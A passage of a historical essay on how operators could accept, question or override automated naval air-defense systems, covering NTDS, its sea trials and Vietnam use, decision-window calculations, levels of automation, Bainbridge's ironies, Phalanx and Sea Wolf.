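5. Show the position of the recommended ship or fighter, and the point where its weapon would meet the target.

The first step matters because the nearest aircraft is not always the most urgent. An aircraft 60 nautical miles away, flying straight at the ship at 500 knots, will arrive in about seven minutes. Another may be 40 miles away but on a course that never brings it closer than 30 miles.

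Because the program ranked unidentified aircraft along with hostile ones, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could appear on the list.

A committee of 13 wrote the ranking rules. Two naval officers chaired it, and the other members were civilian specialists in weapons and tracking. They collected the existing rules of air defense and added new ones that took advantage of the computer's speed. Some of the rules relied on estimates, such as the range of an enemy missile. If an estimate was wrong, the program would miscalculate how soon an attacker could fire, and nothing in the list would alert the officer on watch to the error.

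### Accepting, changing or ignoring a recommendation

The ship's weapons coordinator dealt with the recommendation at an NTDS console, using "action buttons" to send decisions to the computer. Boslaugh's chapters describe these choices:

| Choice | What the operator did | What the computer did |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Paired the recommended weapon with the track | Drew a pairing line between them on the screens of every ship in the network |
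| Change the weapon | Asked for trial intercepts from other ships or fighters, then chose one | Showed where each would meet the target, then drew the line for the chosen pair |
| Add a weapon | Assigned a further weapon to the same track | Drew another pairing line |
| Question the answer | Entered new data or conditions and asked again | Calculated a new recommendation |
| Ignore | Made no pairing | Left the recommendation as advice |

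The last row is an inference from the others. Because a pairing needed the coordinator's decision, weapon assignment was a case of management by consent. A pairing was not an order to fire, since somebody still had to work the firing key. The pairing lines let crews on other ships notice when two ships were about to fire missiles at the same aircraft.

Trial intercepts made it easier to question a recommendation. If an officer preferred another ship's missile, the computer could show whether it would reach the target and where, so the officer did not have to work out the geometry on paper. But the computer used the same tracks to test the alternative as it had for the recommendation, so a misplaced track would make both results wrong.

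The operators' one good way to catch that kind of error was to compare the console's symbols with the raw radar picture, which the designers required to stay visible beneath them. An operator could see a symbol drift away from the radar echo it was supposed to mark, much as a rangekeeper operator could see that two pointers did not match. However, the operator could not tell from the raw echo whose aircraft it was. The early system also depended on people to enter every radar track, by placing a cursor on the echo with a trackball.

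Ships exchanged tracks over an automatic radio link, which replaced much of the reading aloud. When several ships followed the same aircraft, their computers sent only the track with the highest "quality". The programmers based this score mainly on how often an operator had recently updated the position. A track with the wrong identity could therefore still score highly, which would have misled an officer who took "quality" to mean overall reliability.

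### Reading the computer's orders to a pilot

The air intercept controller, who guided fighters toward their targets, had the job closest to relaying a machine's advice. Before launch he typed in each fighter's type, weapons and fuel. When he selected an attacker, the computer worked out trial intercepts and showed which fighter was best placed. He chose a fighter, and the computer calculated the speed, heading and height it should fly. He read these to the pilot over the radio and watched the fighter's progress on his screen.

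The controller still chose the target and the fighter. He then relayed the computer's orders to the pilot by voice. This was slower than an electronic link, and either man could mishear a number, but it gave both a chance to notice a bad order. If an order would send the fighter the wrong way, the controller could see this on his screen and withhold it, and the pilot could question a heading that seemed odd.

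With a data link, later known as Link 4, the controller could have the computer send its orders straight to a suitably equipped fighter instead of reading them aloud. The pilot could then follow the orders himself from a cockpit display or let the link control the autopilot. With the autopilot, no person had to carry out each order, and the arrangement became management by exception.

The aircrew took control of the intercept once they could find the target by eye or with their own radar. This gave them information independent of the ship, but only late in the intercept, when the fighter might already be close to an aircraft that the ship's crew had misidentified. The aircrew could still hold their fire.

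Boslaugh's *The Naval Tactical Data System in Combat* reports that Chief Operations Specialist Larry Nowell controlled more than 1,500 intercepts from two ships off Vietnam. More than 100 were combat intercepts, and fighters under his control shot down 13 aircraft. Most intercepts in the war had other purposes, such as identifying an unknown aircraft or guiding one short of fuel to a tanker. Nowell's totals show that a skilled controller could use NTDS very effectively, but they do not measure how often he changed or held back what the computer gave him.

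### The sea trials of 1961 and 1962

The Navy tested NTDS at sea from October 1961 to April 1962 on the carrier *Oriskany* and the guided missile frigates *King* and *Mahan*. The test attacks began with a few aircraft and grew to as many as 20 groups approaching from different directions and altitudes.

The programs caused far more trouble than the equipment. During earlier tests ashore, an operator who pressed two action buttons at once could crash the system, and sailors called such sequences "coffee break combinations" because they could rest while the programmers looked for the fault. At sea the programs failed at least once a day and sometimes three or four times. One wrong instruction in *Oriskany*'s program occasionally set a clock to zero and stopped all three of the ship's computers, a few times in the middle of a mass attack. Operators would have had no working control over NTDS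 during these stoppages.

In another failure, operators noticed that the computer's symbols didn't match the radar picture but misunderstood why. Each ship reported its tracks relative to its own position, so when its computer had that position wrong, the symbols it sent appeared miles from the real aircraft on other ships' screens. Operators there saw an echo with no symbol on it, took it for a new aircraft and started another track. The network sometimes held three tracks for one aircraft. The raw radar picture was accurate, but operators needed to know about the navigation error to interpret it correctly. The programmers fixed the problem with a routine that used radar to measure the ships' positions relative to one another.

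Senior officers who visited the ships sat at the consoles and tried the threat evaluation program. Lieutenant Commander Chandler Swallow, who ran the evaluation, found them uneasy about giving up their judgment to a machine. He came to believe the speed bothered them most, because a recommendation appeared by the time they had lifted a finger from the button. He kept reminding them that the computer gave recommendations, not orders, and that they could add information and ask again.

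His reply was correct about their authority but did not fully answer the worry. An officer who received an answer that quickly had not seen anyone work it out, so he had little to go on if he doubted it. Asking again and finding the extra information both took time. A 1961 proposal even included a time limit for an officer's override.

Swallow reported that when NTDS worked, it was ten times as fast and accurate as the manual teams. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had worked in the office that sponsored NTDS and had co-chaired the committee that wrote the threat-ranking rules. The admiral who ran the testing organization during the trials had also sponsored the project. Boslaugh acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest but sees it as a sign that the Navy's leaders were determined to find and fix any problems.

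The evaluators reported the daily failures, which makes their other findings more believable. But they compared NTDS with manual teams in earlier exercises, who had not faced the same attacks. They scored the system by counting aircraft detected and tracked, simulated missile and gun engagements, and successful intercepts, none of which measured how often an officer caught a bad recommendation. The Navy approved NTDS for full service in March 1963, after the programmers had spent most of another year correcting it.

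### The captains' objection

In 1962 several officers about to take command of new missile frigates learned that their ships would carry NTDS. Some came to the project office to say that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do". They were especially firm that no computer would fire their nuclear-tipped missiles, and said they would go to sea with the system switched off.

Boslaugh and his colleagues told officers that the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) was an aid to their judgment and would never fire a weapon on its own. They did not mention that a captain who refused to use it would probably lose his command at once and might face a court-martial. A captain was therefore free to reject any single recommendation, but not to refuse the system altogether. Boslaugh has little reason to invent this detail, because it makes his office look less candid.

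Other officers worried about depending on a machine that might break down. In May 1961 Commander Joseph Stoutenburgh of the project office flew to Hawaii to answer the Pacific Fleet's staff. According to Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*, Stoutenburgh assured them that if the computers failed, the consoles would still work as ordinary radar screens, and the crew would still have voice radio and the old plotting boards. When the staff pressed him for his own concerns, he said his main one was that without NTDS their big ships stood no chance against a massed Soviet air attack.

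Both of Stoutenburgh's points were reasonable, but the second weakened the first. The plotting boards were adequate for a quiet watch, but the exercises of 1948 and 1950 had shown the Navy that they were inadequate against the kind of attack that made NTDS necessary. A crew that distrusted the computer during such an attack would still have had to fall back on the boards.

### How the firing key moved

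In the first NTDS ships, the computer advised on weapons, but other equipment controlled them. A separate weapons direction system usually had three consoles for entering tracks and two for directing the engagement. The fire control system coordinator used one of these two to assign targets to the missile and gun systems, and the engagement controller used the other to order missiles onto the launcher and fire them. NTDS sent its most urgent targets to the weapons direction system through a converter, because the NTDS computers were digital and the weapons equipment was analog.

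The Navy had kept the unproven NTDS separate from the weapons direction system so that an NTDS failure would not disable the weapons. By early 1960 the project officers had enough confidence in NTDS to question the duplication. In May, Stoutenburgh went to the board that decided what new ships would carry and proposed that NTDS absorb the weapons direction system. On his example ships, two NTDS consoles, a weapons control panel and a new data converter would replace five consoles, six refrigerator-sized cabinets and the old converter. The change would save 7,000 pounds high in the ship and 300 cubic feet of space, require two fewer people at battle stations, and pass a target to the weapons a few seconds faster.

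The board agreed, provided the new program fitted into the existing computers. The Navy named the result Weapons Direction System Mark 11. The engagement controller now sat at an NTDS console and used the panel connected to it to choose the missile type, load the launcher and fire. Lights on the panel showed when a missile was on the rail and ready.

Engineers at the Bureau of Naval Weapons, which had always been responsible for this equipment, resented the change. According to a story that Boslaugh calls a legend, one of them retired on hearing that the firing key would move. Some of the bureau's officers demanded that Lieutenant Commander Joseph Randolph, who was designing the new system, promise in writing to resign from the Navy if it failed, and he wrote the letter. The frigate *Wainwright* entered service with the first Mark 11 in January 1966, and that summer her crew shot down six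 targets in tests.

A person still had to work the key, but he now did so at a console fed by the same computer that had ranked the target and recommended the weapon. Under the old arrangement, separate operators had entered tracks into separate equipment, which provided a limited check. If an NTDS operator put a track in the wrong place, somebody at the other consoles might have noticed the difference. A radar fault would have affected both sets of tracks, because they came from the same search radars. Mark 11 removed the second set of tracks and the operators who entered them.

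Before a missile launch, a narrow-beamed fire control radar had to find the target and lock on to it, which provided the one remaining independent measurement of the target's position. The radar's analog computer sent that position back to the NTDS console, with the predicted point of impact and a recommended time to fire. An engagement controller could therefore discover that NTDS had the target's position wrong, but not that it had misidentified the target.

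### Vietnam

From 1966, NTDS ships kept watch over the Gulf of Tonkin in what the Navy called the Positive Identification Radar Advisory Zone. A ship about 30 miles off North Vietnam tracked every aircraft in some 50,000 square miles. Its crew received flight plans in advance and checked friendly aircraft in and out, so unidentified aircraft stood out. The crew did not automatically fire on these aircraft, and unless one posed an immediate threat, they sent a fighter to look at it.

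The zone usually held about 100 aircraft and sometimes more than 300. The first cruisers to try the job with manual plotting could not keep up. The cruiser *Chicago*, newly fitted with NTDS, managed it in June 1966, and the Navy assigned only NTDS ships after that. This is better evidence for the system than the sea trials, because the crews faced real traffic and the fleet had to choose which ships to send.

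Even so, the operators limited how many aircraft NTDS could track. One operator could keep about five tracks accurate for a sustained period, so the six trackers on a frigate could handle about 30. When they were busiest, they had little time to look for new aircraft, including hostile ones. In 1967 the frigate *Belknap* received a device that fed the replies of friendly aircraft to IFF challenges straight into the computer, leaving operators more attention for unknown aircraft. That December her captain reported that the device had greatly reduced the work of tracking friendly aircraft and was "absolutely essential" for the duty. His message is a valuable check on Boslaugh because he used the system and wrote at the time.

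Crews without NTDS could also persuade themselves that false contacts were real. On the night of August 4, 1964, the destroyers *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* spent two hours in the Gulf of Tonkin firing at torpedo boats that were not there. Waves probably caused some of the radar contacts. Once the ships opened fire, their own shell splashes probably caused more, where the crews expected to see boats.

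In the spring of 1972 the frigate *Sterett* had a more ambiguous encounter. Her crew had aimed a missile fire control radar at a fast surface contact when the radar shifted by itself to something in the air. The radar's designers had programmed it to treat any object rising from a surface target as a missile fired at the ship. Seconds later the electronic warfare operators reported a signal they identified as the homing radar of a Soviet-built Styx anti-ship missile. The crew fired two missiles, and the object disappeared from radar.

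The crew had kept control of the launch, but the radar had already moved to the new target and was treating it as a missile. A report from their own colleagues seemed to confirm this. To override the radar's classification, the crew would have had to doubt both sources within seconds. Analysts later concluded that the target was probably not a Styx missile, mainly because they believed that North Vietnam had none at the time.

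On July 19, 1972, Lieutenant Ralph Muse was in charge of the watch in the combat information center of the frigate *Biddle*. Translators listening to North Vietnamese radio told him to check the area south of Hanoi. The weapons coordinator found two aircraft heading for the ship and within seconds had both missile radars locked on the leader. The aircraft were less than nine miles away, about a minute from the ship if they were flying at 500 knots, as the next group did. Muse called for the captain but fired two missiles before the captain arrived. He did not have time to ask the fleet's command center for permission. The leading aircraft disappeared from radar and the other turned back.

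Muse could stop the engagement as well as start it, since nothing would launch without his order. The translators had given him information from outside the radar system, and he was willing to act on his own judgment. In his accounts of *Sterett* and *Biddle*, Boslaugh mentions no officer rejecting a computer's recommendation, so the accounts are better evidence of how quickly a crew could approve a recommendation than of how well it could reject one.

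About fifteen minutes later, three more aircraft came in at 500 knots, so low that *Biddle*'s crew first saw them seven miles out, about 50 seconds away. The missile radars had trouble locking on. Captain Edward Carter, who had by then reached the combat information center, turned the ship side-on to the attackers and ordered the guns to fire a barrage level across the water into the aircraft's path. The guns kept firing until the radars locked on and the crew could fire two more missiles.

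## The theory of override: how much time a person has and what the time is for

On 1 March 1961, seven months before the NTDS sea trials began, a student at the US Naval War College finished *The Role of Computers in Operations at Sea*, a thesis on which decisions a computer ought to make. It shows what one officer thought, not what the Navy had decided. The college's archive lists the author as R.E. Fowler, and the thesis cites a lecture on NTDS that a Commander R.E. Fowler, presumably the same man, had given there a year earlier. In the thesis, Fowler said he was not technically qualified and was writing for officers who weren't either.

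### What Fowler wanted to automate

Fowler first asked which decisions a computer could make. Programmers would have to know months ahead that a problem would arise, list the possible actions and their outcomes, and put a value on each outcome. This limited automation to problems that recurred in the same form or that somebody had fully anticipated. The problems also had to be "puzzles", which have one correct answer that calculation can find. He contrasted these with "difficulties", which have no final solution and can only be reduced or avoided by a commander.

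Computers and programming were expensive, so Fowler then asked which of these decisions were worth automating. He thought the best candidates were urgent ones. A program would hold somebody's unhurried best effort, so he expected a computer to decide better than a rushed or distracted officer, though not better than the same officer with time to think.

His examples included assigning weapons to targets, identifying aircraft and submarines, and deciding to fire at ballistic missiles. Identification fits his criteria badly because, although it is repetitive and urgent, judging whether an approaching aircraft is hostile is often closer to a difficulty than a puzzle.

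Fowler thought human override was feasible and desirable. But he suggested a time limit on intervention, because if the Navy automated a decision to make it faster, an officer who hesitated could lose all the time saved. Once the limit passed, the computer's decision would presumably stand, which makes this an early proposal for management by exception.

He also wanted commanders to know, understand and approve the general criteria in the program. They would answer for the programmer's work much as they answered for a subordinate's. In effect, commanders would exercise part of their judgment before any target appeared. The length of the decision window determines how much they can leave until afterwards.

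### Calculating the decision window

Suppose a missile flies straight at a ship at speed *v*, and the ship's radar detects it at distance *D*. The crew must hit it at distance *d* or farther, because debris from a closer hit might still strike the ship. The missile takes (*D* − *d*)/*v* seconds to fly from *D* to *d*.

The crew's interceptor has to reach the second point at the same moment. If its average speed is *u*, it must leave the ship *d*/*u* seconds earlier. The crew also loses *s* seconds to building a usable track before the decision and launching the interceptor after it. The time left is the decision window, *W*:

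*W* = (*D* − *d*)/*v* − *d*/*u* − *s*

The values below are illustrative and don't describe a particular ship. The radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres, so the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is roughly 27.6 km away, where the radar detects it. The closest acceptable intercept is at 5 km, the interceptor averages 600 metres per second, and tracking and launch take 15 seconds.

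| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight from 27.6 km to 5 km | 75.3 s | 26.6 s |
| Minus the interceptor's flight | 8.3 s | 8.3 s |
| Minus tracking and launch | 15.0 s | 15.0 s |
| Decision window | 52.0 s | 3.3 s |

The second missile is less than three times as fast as the first, but it leaves the crew about one sixteenth as much time. The interceptor's flight and the delays together take 23.3 seconds in both cases, which is nearly all the time available against the faster missile. At a missile speed of about 970 metres per second, the crew has no time left.

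Designers can give the operator some more time. Raising the radar to 30 metres extends detection range by about 4 km, which adds 14 seconds against the slower missile and 5 against the faster. Cutting tracking and launch to 10 seconds adds 5 seconds against either. Another ship or an aircraft might report the missile much sooner. A high-flying aircraft would also come over the radar's horizon far earlier than one skimming the sea.

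### Several attackers at once

If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer judges each separately, the officer has 13 of the 52 seconds for each missile. With four of the faster missiles, the officer has less than a second for each.

The equipment can shorten the window further if the ship can guide only one interceptor at a time. To hit the last missile at 5 km, the crew must first hit the one before it farther out, and an interceptor takes longer to get there. With the values above, each interceptor's flight is one and a half times as long as the next one's.

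| Missiles at 300 m/s | Interceptor flights, in order | Time for the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 s | 52.0 s |
| 2 | 12.5 s, 8.3 s | 39.5 s |
| 3 | 18.8 s, 12.5 s, 8.3 s | 20.8 s |
| 4 | 28.1 s, 18.8 s, 12.5 s, 8.3 s | None |

The crew can make later decisions while earlier interceptors are in flight, so it has the least time for the first decision. If two missiles approach at 850 metres per second, the two interceptor flights together take longer than the missiles take to reach the ship, so the ship could not stop both even if tracking, launch and the human decision took no time.

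The second row also applies to a single missile if the crew wants to see whether its first shot missed before firing again. The crew then has 39.5 seconds, minus the time it takes to judge the result.

An officer who spends ten seconds checking one doubtful track has ten fewer seconds for the others. Approving the whole group together saves time, but if one of the tracks is a friendly aircraft, it gets approved with the rest.

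### How sure to be before firing

Whether to fire depends on the probability *p* that the track is hostile, the harm *M* that would result from leaving an attacker alone, and the harm *F* that would result from firing on something that is not an attacker.

If the crew fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *pM*. Firing costs less when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

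*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If failing to fire on an attacker and firing on a harmless aircraft are equally bad, the crew should fire when the track is more likely hostile than not. If failing to fire is four times as bad, the threshold falls to a 20 percent chance that the track is hostile. If firing on a harmless aircraft is nine times as bad, because it may be an airliner, the threshold rises to 90 percent.

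Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a fuller version that also counts the benefits of right decisions. In their main numerical example, the threshold is 40 percent. They point out that a system's designers and operators may value the outcomes differently and so want different thresholds.

Fowler had already named the lack of a valid scale of military worth as a major obstacle to automatic decisions in 1961. Nobody has an agreed value for an airliner or a destroyer. But any program that decides when to fire contains some ratio between such values, even if nobody wrote it down, and a commander who approves the program accepts that ratio.

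### What happens when the operator is late

Suppose the machine recommends firing on 100 tracks, of which 90 are hostile, and the operator responds too late on 20 of the 100. If those 20 are typical, they include 18 attackers and two aircraft that are not hostile. Under management by consent, the ship fires on none of the 20, so 18 attackers get through this layer of defence. Under management by exception, the ship fires on all 20, including the two that are not hostile.

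The average loss from each late response is *pM* under consent and (1 − *p*)*F* under exception. These are the same two quantities as before, so exception gives the smaller loss when *p* is above the firing threshold, and consent does when *p* is below it. The best default when the operator responds too late is therefore whatever the crew would choose on the machine's evidence alone.

*p* changes with the circumstances, but the mode switch stays in the same position until someone moves it. During a mass raid, nearly every fast inbound track may be hostile. A week later, when airliners are flying again, the same display might be wrong far more often.

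Douer and Meyer find that consent and exception can give the person equal influence over the outcome, since the only difference is whether the person must act to approve an engagement or to stop it. They acknowledge that they reach this result by leaving time out of the model. An alert operator with 52 seconds might nearly always respond, so the default would rarely matter, but with three seconds the default would determine the outcome of most engagements.

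### Why more time may not help

Suppose the machine labels 100 tracks hostile, and 90 of them are. The operator knows this rate but has nothing else to tell the tracks apart. If the operator vetoes ten at random, those vetoes will spare, on average, nine hostile aircraft and one that is not.

If the operator fires on a fraction *r* of these tracks, the expected loss per track is *r*(1 − *p*)*F* + (1 − *r*)*pM*. This is linear in *r*, so it is lowest when the operator fires on all of the tracks or on none. Programmers could have written either rule into the machine beforehand. The expression doesn't depend on time, so looking at the same label for longer doesn't give the operator a better choice.

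The operator can improve on the machine's judgment by using information the machine did not use. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that an aircraft is hostile. Its pilot then answers a radio call correctly, which a friendly pilot is 50 times as likely to do as a hostile one. The odds that the aircraft is hostile fall to 9 to 50, a probability of about 15 percent. A crew whose threshold for firing is 40 percent should now hold its fire, but a crew whose threshold is 10 percent should still shoot despite this good evidence.

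The decision window gives the crew time to gather this kind of evidence. If the call and the answer take 20 seconds, they fit in a 52-second window but not in a three-second one. Extra seconds are useful when they let the crew finish a check that could move the probability across the threshold.

The person may also reason better than the program from the same raw data, for instance by spotting a flight pattern that its rules ignore. The machine's label then omits information that the operator can recover from the data. An operator whose threshold differs from the designers' can do better by his or her own standard without learning anything new, although it would be better to apply a blanket veto of this kind in advance by changing the settings.

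Douer and Meyer measure the person's influence as the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once one knows the machine's classification. The share ranges from zero, when the classification always determines the action, to one, when it has no effect on the action. They assume that the person and the machine observe unrelated features of the target, such as its appearance and its radar signature.

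When the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, the person's share fell below 20 percent. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. The share was about 40 to 60 percent when both were equally good. When both were equally poor, it rose to between 60 and 80 percent because the machine was then of little help.

These figures are for an ideally rational operator who knows exactly how reliable the machine is. They also measure influence, whether good or bad. An operator who vetoed tracks at random would score above zero while making the ship's decisions worse.

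### Choosing between the person and the machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a test for deciding whether to assign a whole detection task to a human or a machine. The test uses the rates at which each misses real events and raises false alarms, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and how common the events are. They wrote it for equipment failures, but the same calculation works equally well for detecting attackers.

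In an invented case, the machine misses 2 percent of attackers and wrongly fires on 5 percent of other aircraft. The operator misses 20 percent of attackers, mostly by being late, and wrongly fires on 1 percent of other aircraft. Both kinds of error are equally harmful. In a raid where half of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the machine makes 35 errors and the operator 105. On a peacetime patrol where 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the machine makes about 50 errors and the operator about 12.

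The crew and equipment were the same in both cases, but the better choice changed because attackers became rare. With these numbers, the break-even point is a hostile share of about 18 percent. A navy that measured its system's error rates in a simulated mass attack could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a quiet patrol.

### Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation

Engineers often describe the division of work between person and computer with a ten-level list from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It covers the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. The Office of Naval Research paid for Thomas Sheridan's work on this at MIT, according to a report from the Naval Ocean Systems Center, but the work was not about weapons.

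| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and hands the computer a job to carry out |
| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer carries out the action if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer tells the person what it will do in plenty of time to stop it |
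| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must report what it did |
| 8 | It reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | It reports only if it decides that the person should know |
| 10 | It also decides whether to do the job at all |

Level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. NTDS's weapon recommendations were at about level 3, and a fighter's autopilot following the ship's data link was closer to level 6.

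The undersea origin matters because a mechanical arm can usually stop and wait. The operator of an experimental arm at Sheridan's laboratory could press a button to stop it, and it stayed still until he told it to continue. A crew facing a missile can also stop its own weapon, but the missile continues to approach.

One of several criticisms of the list is that a ship has no single level, since its crew can automate some steps of an engagement and not others. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered this by dividing the work into four functions, each of which could have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

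The steps also differ in kind. Levels 2 to 6 mostly concern who decides, while levels 7 to 9 concern what the person is told afterwards. Moving from 5 to 6 reverses what happens when the operator is silent, whereas moving from 7 to 8 changes only the reporting. The list can still be useful as a catalogue of arrangements, as long as readers do not treat the levels as evenly spaced.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected in 2002 to the idea that designers can hand a task to a machine and leave the rest of the person's job unchanged. Automation creates new work, such as working out what the machine is doing. Parasuraman and his colleagues had partly anticipated this by telling designers to judge each level of automation by its effects on the operator's workload, awareness and skill. But in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving up such levels, partly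 because people took them to mean that a vehicle always operates at one level.

The scale's most serious gap for override is that it doesn't specify how much time the operator has. Level 6 assumes "plenty" of time. The 2000 version gives the operator a restricted time to veto, which is more realistic but could mean either 52 seconds or three. Two systems can therefore be at the same level even if only one gives its operator enough time to override it.

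### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what automation does to the person who has to step in. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She began with designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They leave him only the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often with little support.

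One of those tasks is monitoring, and Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same kind of job, with very high responsibility and very little to do. A crew tracking 100 aircraft has too much to do, so this part of Bainbridge's argument applies best to a ship on a quiet patrol.

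Bainbridge called monitoring a decision-making computer an impossible task for a person. Designers install the computer because it can weigh more factors, more quickly, than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

Checking is impossible if it means repeating the computer's calculation, but an officer can find out that the target is an airliner without doing that. Her argument therefore applies mainly to an operator who has only the computer's output.

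Taking over is also hard. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually run plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act suddenly lacks that picture and must decide on minimal information. A captain called to the combat information center during an engagement is in much the same position, and 52 seconds would not be enough to catch up.

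Her advice therefore depends on how fast things go wrong. If a plant can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, he can shut it down by hand. If he has less time, he needs to have practised his responses on a realistic simulator until they are almost automatic. If failure comes within a few seconds and without warning, the response must be automated. She concludes that if no reliable automated response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

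A warship does not fit the last case neatly. A plant's designers can usually name a safe state in advance, such as shutdown. A warship's crew has no safe option when a fast-moving contact is of uncertain identity, because firing and holding fire both carry risk. An automatic response only fixes in advance which risk the crew will take.

For slower decisions, Bainbridge suggested that the computer use methods and a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. An operator who disagreed with the computer could then find the step in its reasoning that he disputed. On a ship, the extra seconds would reduce the time available for the decision. She also cited an experiment in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

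She expected the most reliable systems to need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would get the least practice from ordinary work. Simulators could not reproduce failures that nobody had imagined, so she wanted operators to practise general problem-solving as well as set responses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and criticises specialists who treat variation in how people work mainly as a fault to control. Override requires some variation, because an operator trained to respond exactly as the program does would never have a reason to stop it.

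## Automatic modes and the controls left to the crew, from the 1970s

Bainbridge advised automating any response that had to come within seconds. By the 1970s, navies had to respond that quickly to anti-ship missiles. In *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a discussion held by the Washington think tank CSIS, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explains that the US Navy expected Soviet ships and bombers to fire many missiles at a carrier group almost simultaneously. The Navy knew, partly from failed live firings in the 1960s, that its weapons could not stop such an attack.

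Digital fire control made an automatic response practical. Changing an analog fire control computer could take two years or more, because engineers had to design, build and install new parts. Changing a digital computer's program took a few months, as Boslaugh reports in *First-Hand: Legacy of NTDS*. By 1972 the Navy had tried digital computers at sea with all three of its main anti-aircraft missiles. Later, crews could write firing rules themselves and switch them on in seconds. Whoever chose the settings therefore made part of the decision to fire before the target appeared. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counts at least 30 countries with defenses that can work this way under human supervision.

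### The Phalanx gun

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun with its own radars, meant to destroy missiles that have got past a ship's other defenses. The US Navy tested it at sea in 1977 and first deployed it in 1980. In automatic mode it carries out a whole engagement without help from other equipment. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, and NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, from a naval weapons reference site, together give this sequence:

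1. *Search.* A radar scans for approaching missiles and aircraft.
2. *Track.* The system measures how each object is moving, and a second radar follows the target closely enough to aim the gun.
3. *Test.* The computer compares the object with preset criteria for a threat. The version introduced in 1988 ranks the first six threats at about 10,000 yards.
4. *Fire.* That version engages at about 4,000 yards.
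5. *Correct.* The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim to bring the two together.
6. *Stop.* The computer judges whether the gun has destroyed the target and ceases fire.

Spotters used to correct the aim. Phalanx rounds reach a target a mile away in about two seconds, so a person could not usefully call corrections.

The detailed criteria are not public. FAS describes the targets as anti-ship missiles and "high-speed, low-level aircraft", which suggests that the computer tests at least speed and height. FAS lists the range as classified, while NavWeaps gives a maximum effective range of 1,625 yards. That figure is hard to reconcile with an engagement at 4,000 yards unless "engage" includes steps before the gun fires.

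The crew's main choice is between automatic and manual mode. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, part of a Navy manual, lists both for air defense. In manual mode the computer still finds the threat and recommends firing, but the gun does not fire until an operator at a control panel gives the command. Manual mode is therefore management by consent, while automatic mode is management by exception. The ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes an operator switching to automatic when too many missiles are arriving.

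The operator has about 18 seconds between the ranking at 10,000 yards and the engagement at 4,000 yards if a missile flies at 300 meters per second, and about six and a half seconds if it flies at 850. Six and a half seconds may be enough to press a button and act on the computer's recommendation, but it leaves little time to investigate a doubtful one.

In automatic mode, the operator can use a manual override to make the gun disengage. The effect depends partly on whether the crew has selected continuous fire or bursts of 60 or 100 rounds. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a 60-round burst lasts 0.8 seconds, so an operator who takes a second to react cannot stop that burst but can prevent the next one. With continuous fire, the operator can cut the firing short, but the gun fires 75 rounds during each second of delay.

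The operator also needs a reason to intervene, and the gun itself provides little independent evidence. FAS's equipment list includes radars and, on later versions, an infrared camera, but no IFF equipment. The camera helps by letting a person look at the target. *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (National Research Council, 2001) lists it as "man-in-the-loop". The first version with the camera could also fire at boats, helicopters and slow aircraft, which are the targets a person has the most time to examine.

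The published test results mostly concern whether the gun could hit its target. In 1975 a prototype on the hulk of the destroyer *Alfred A. Cunningham* destroyed every missile fired at it. Two years later a gun on the destroyer *Bigelow* picked out small, missile-like targets near islands despite heavy jamming. Neither result shows how well the gun would avoid firing at a friendly aircraft.

The gun was also often out of action. NavWeaps cites Navy records that give its availability as 72 to 81 percent in the late 1990s, but it attributes the figures to a version that had barely entered service by then.

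On some later ships, the crew could control the gun through the ship's central system. According to FAS, the central system then sets the gun's mode and the rules it follows. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, another Navy manual page, describes a Ship Self-Defense System that either shows operators a "recommend engage" message or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself. It can also jam the attacker's radar and launch decoys. One setting could therefore determine the default for several weapons, including a gun that nobody was operating from its own panel.

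### Sea Wolf

Britain's Sea Wolf was a short-range missile for the same job. The Royal Navy first installed the production system in 1978, on the frigate *Broadsword*. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapons Systems* (1977) describes two search radars mounted back to back, one for aircraft and one for the sea surface. The ship's computer tracked each target and calculated how fast it was closing and how far to one side of the ship it would pass. It then ranked the targets, assigned a tracking radar to the most important one, and sent instructions to the tracker and launcher. Marconi Radar History, which reproduces an account by the radar manufacturer's historian Harry Cole, says the radars acquired targets "by entirely automatic means".

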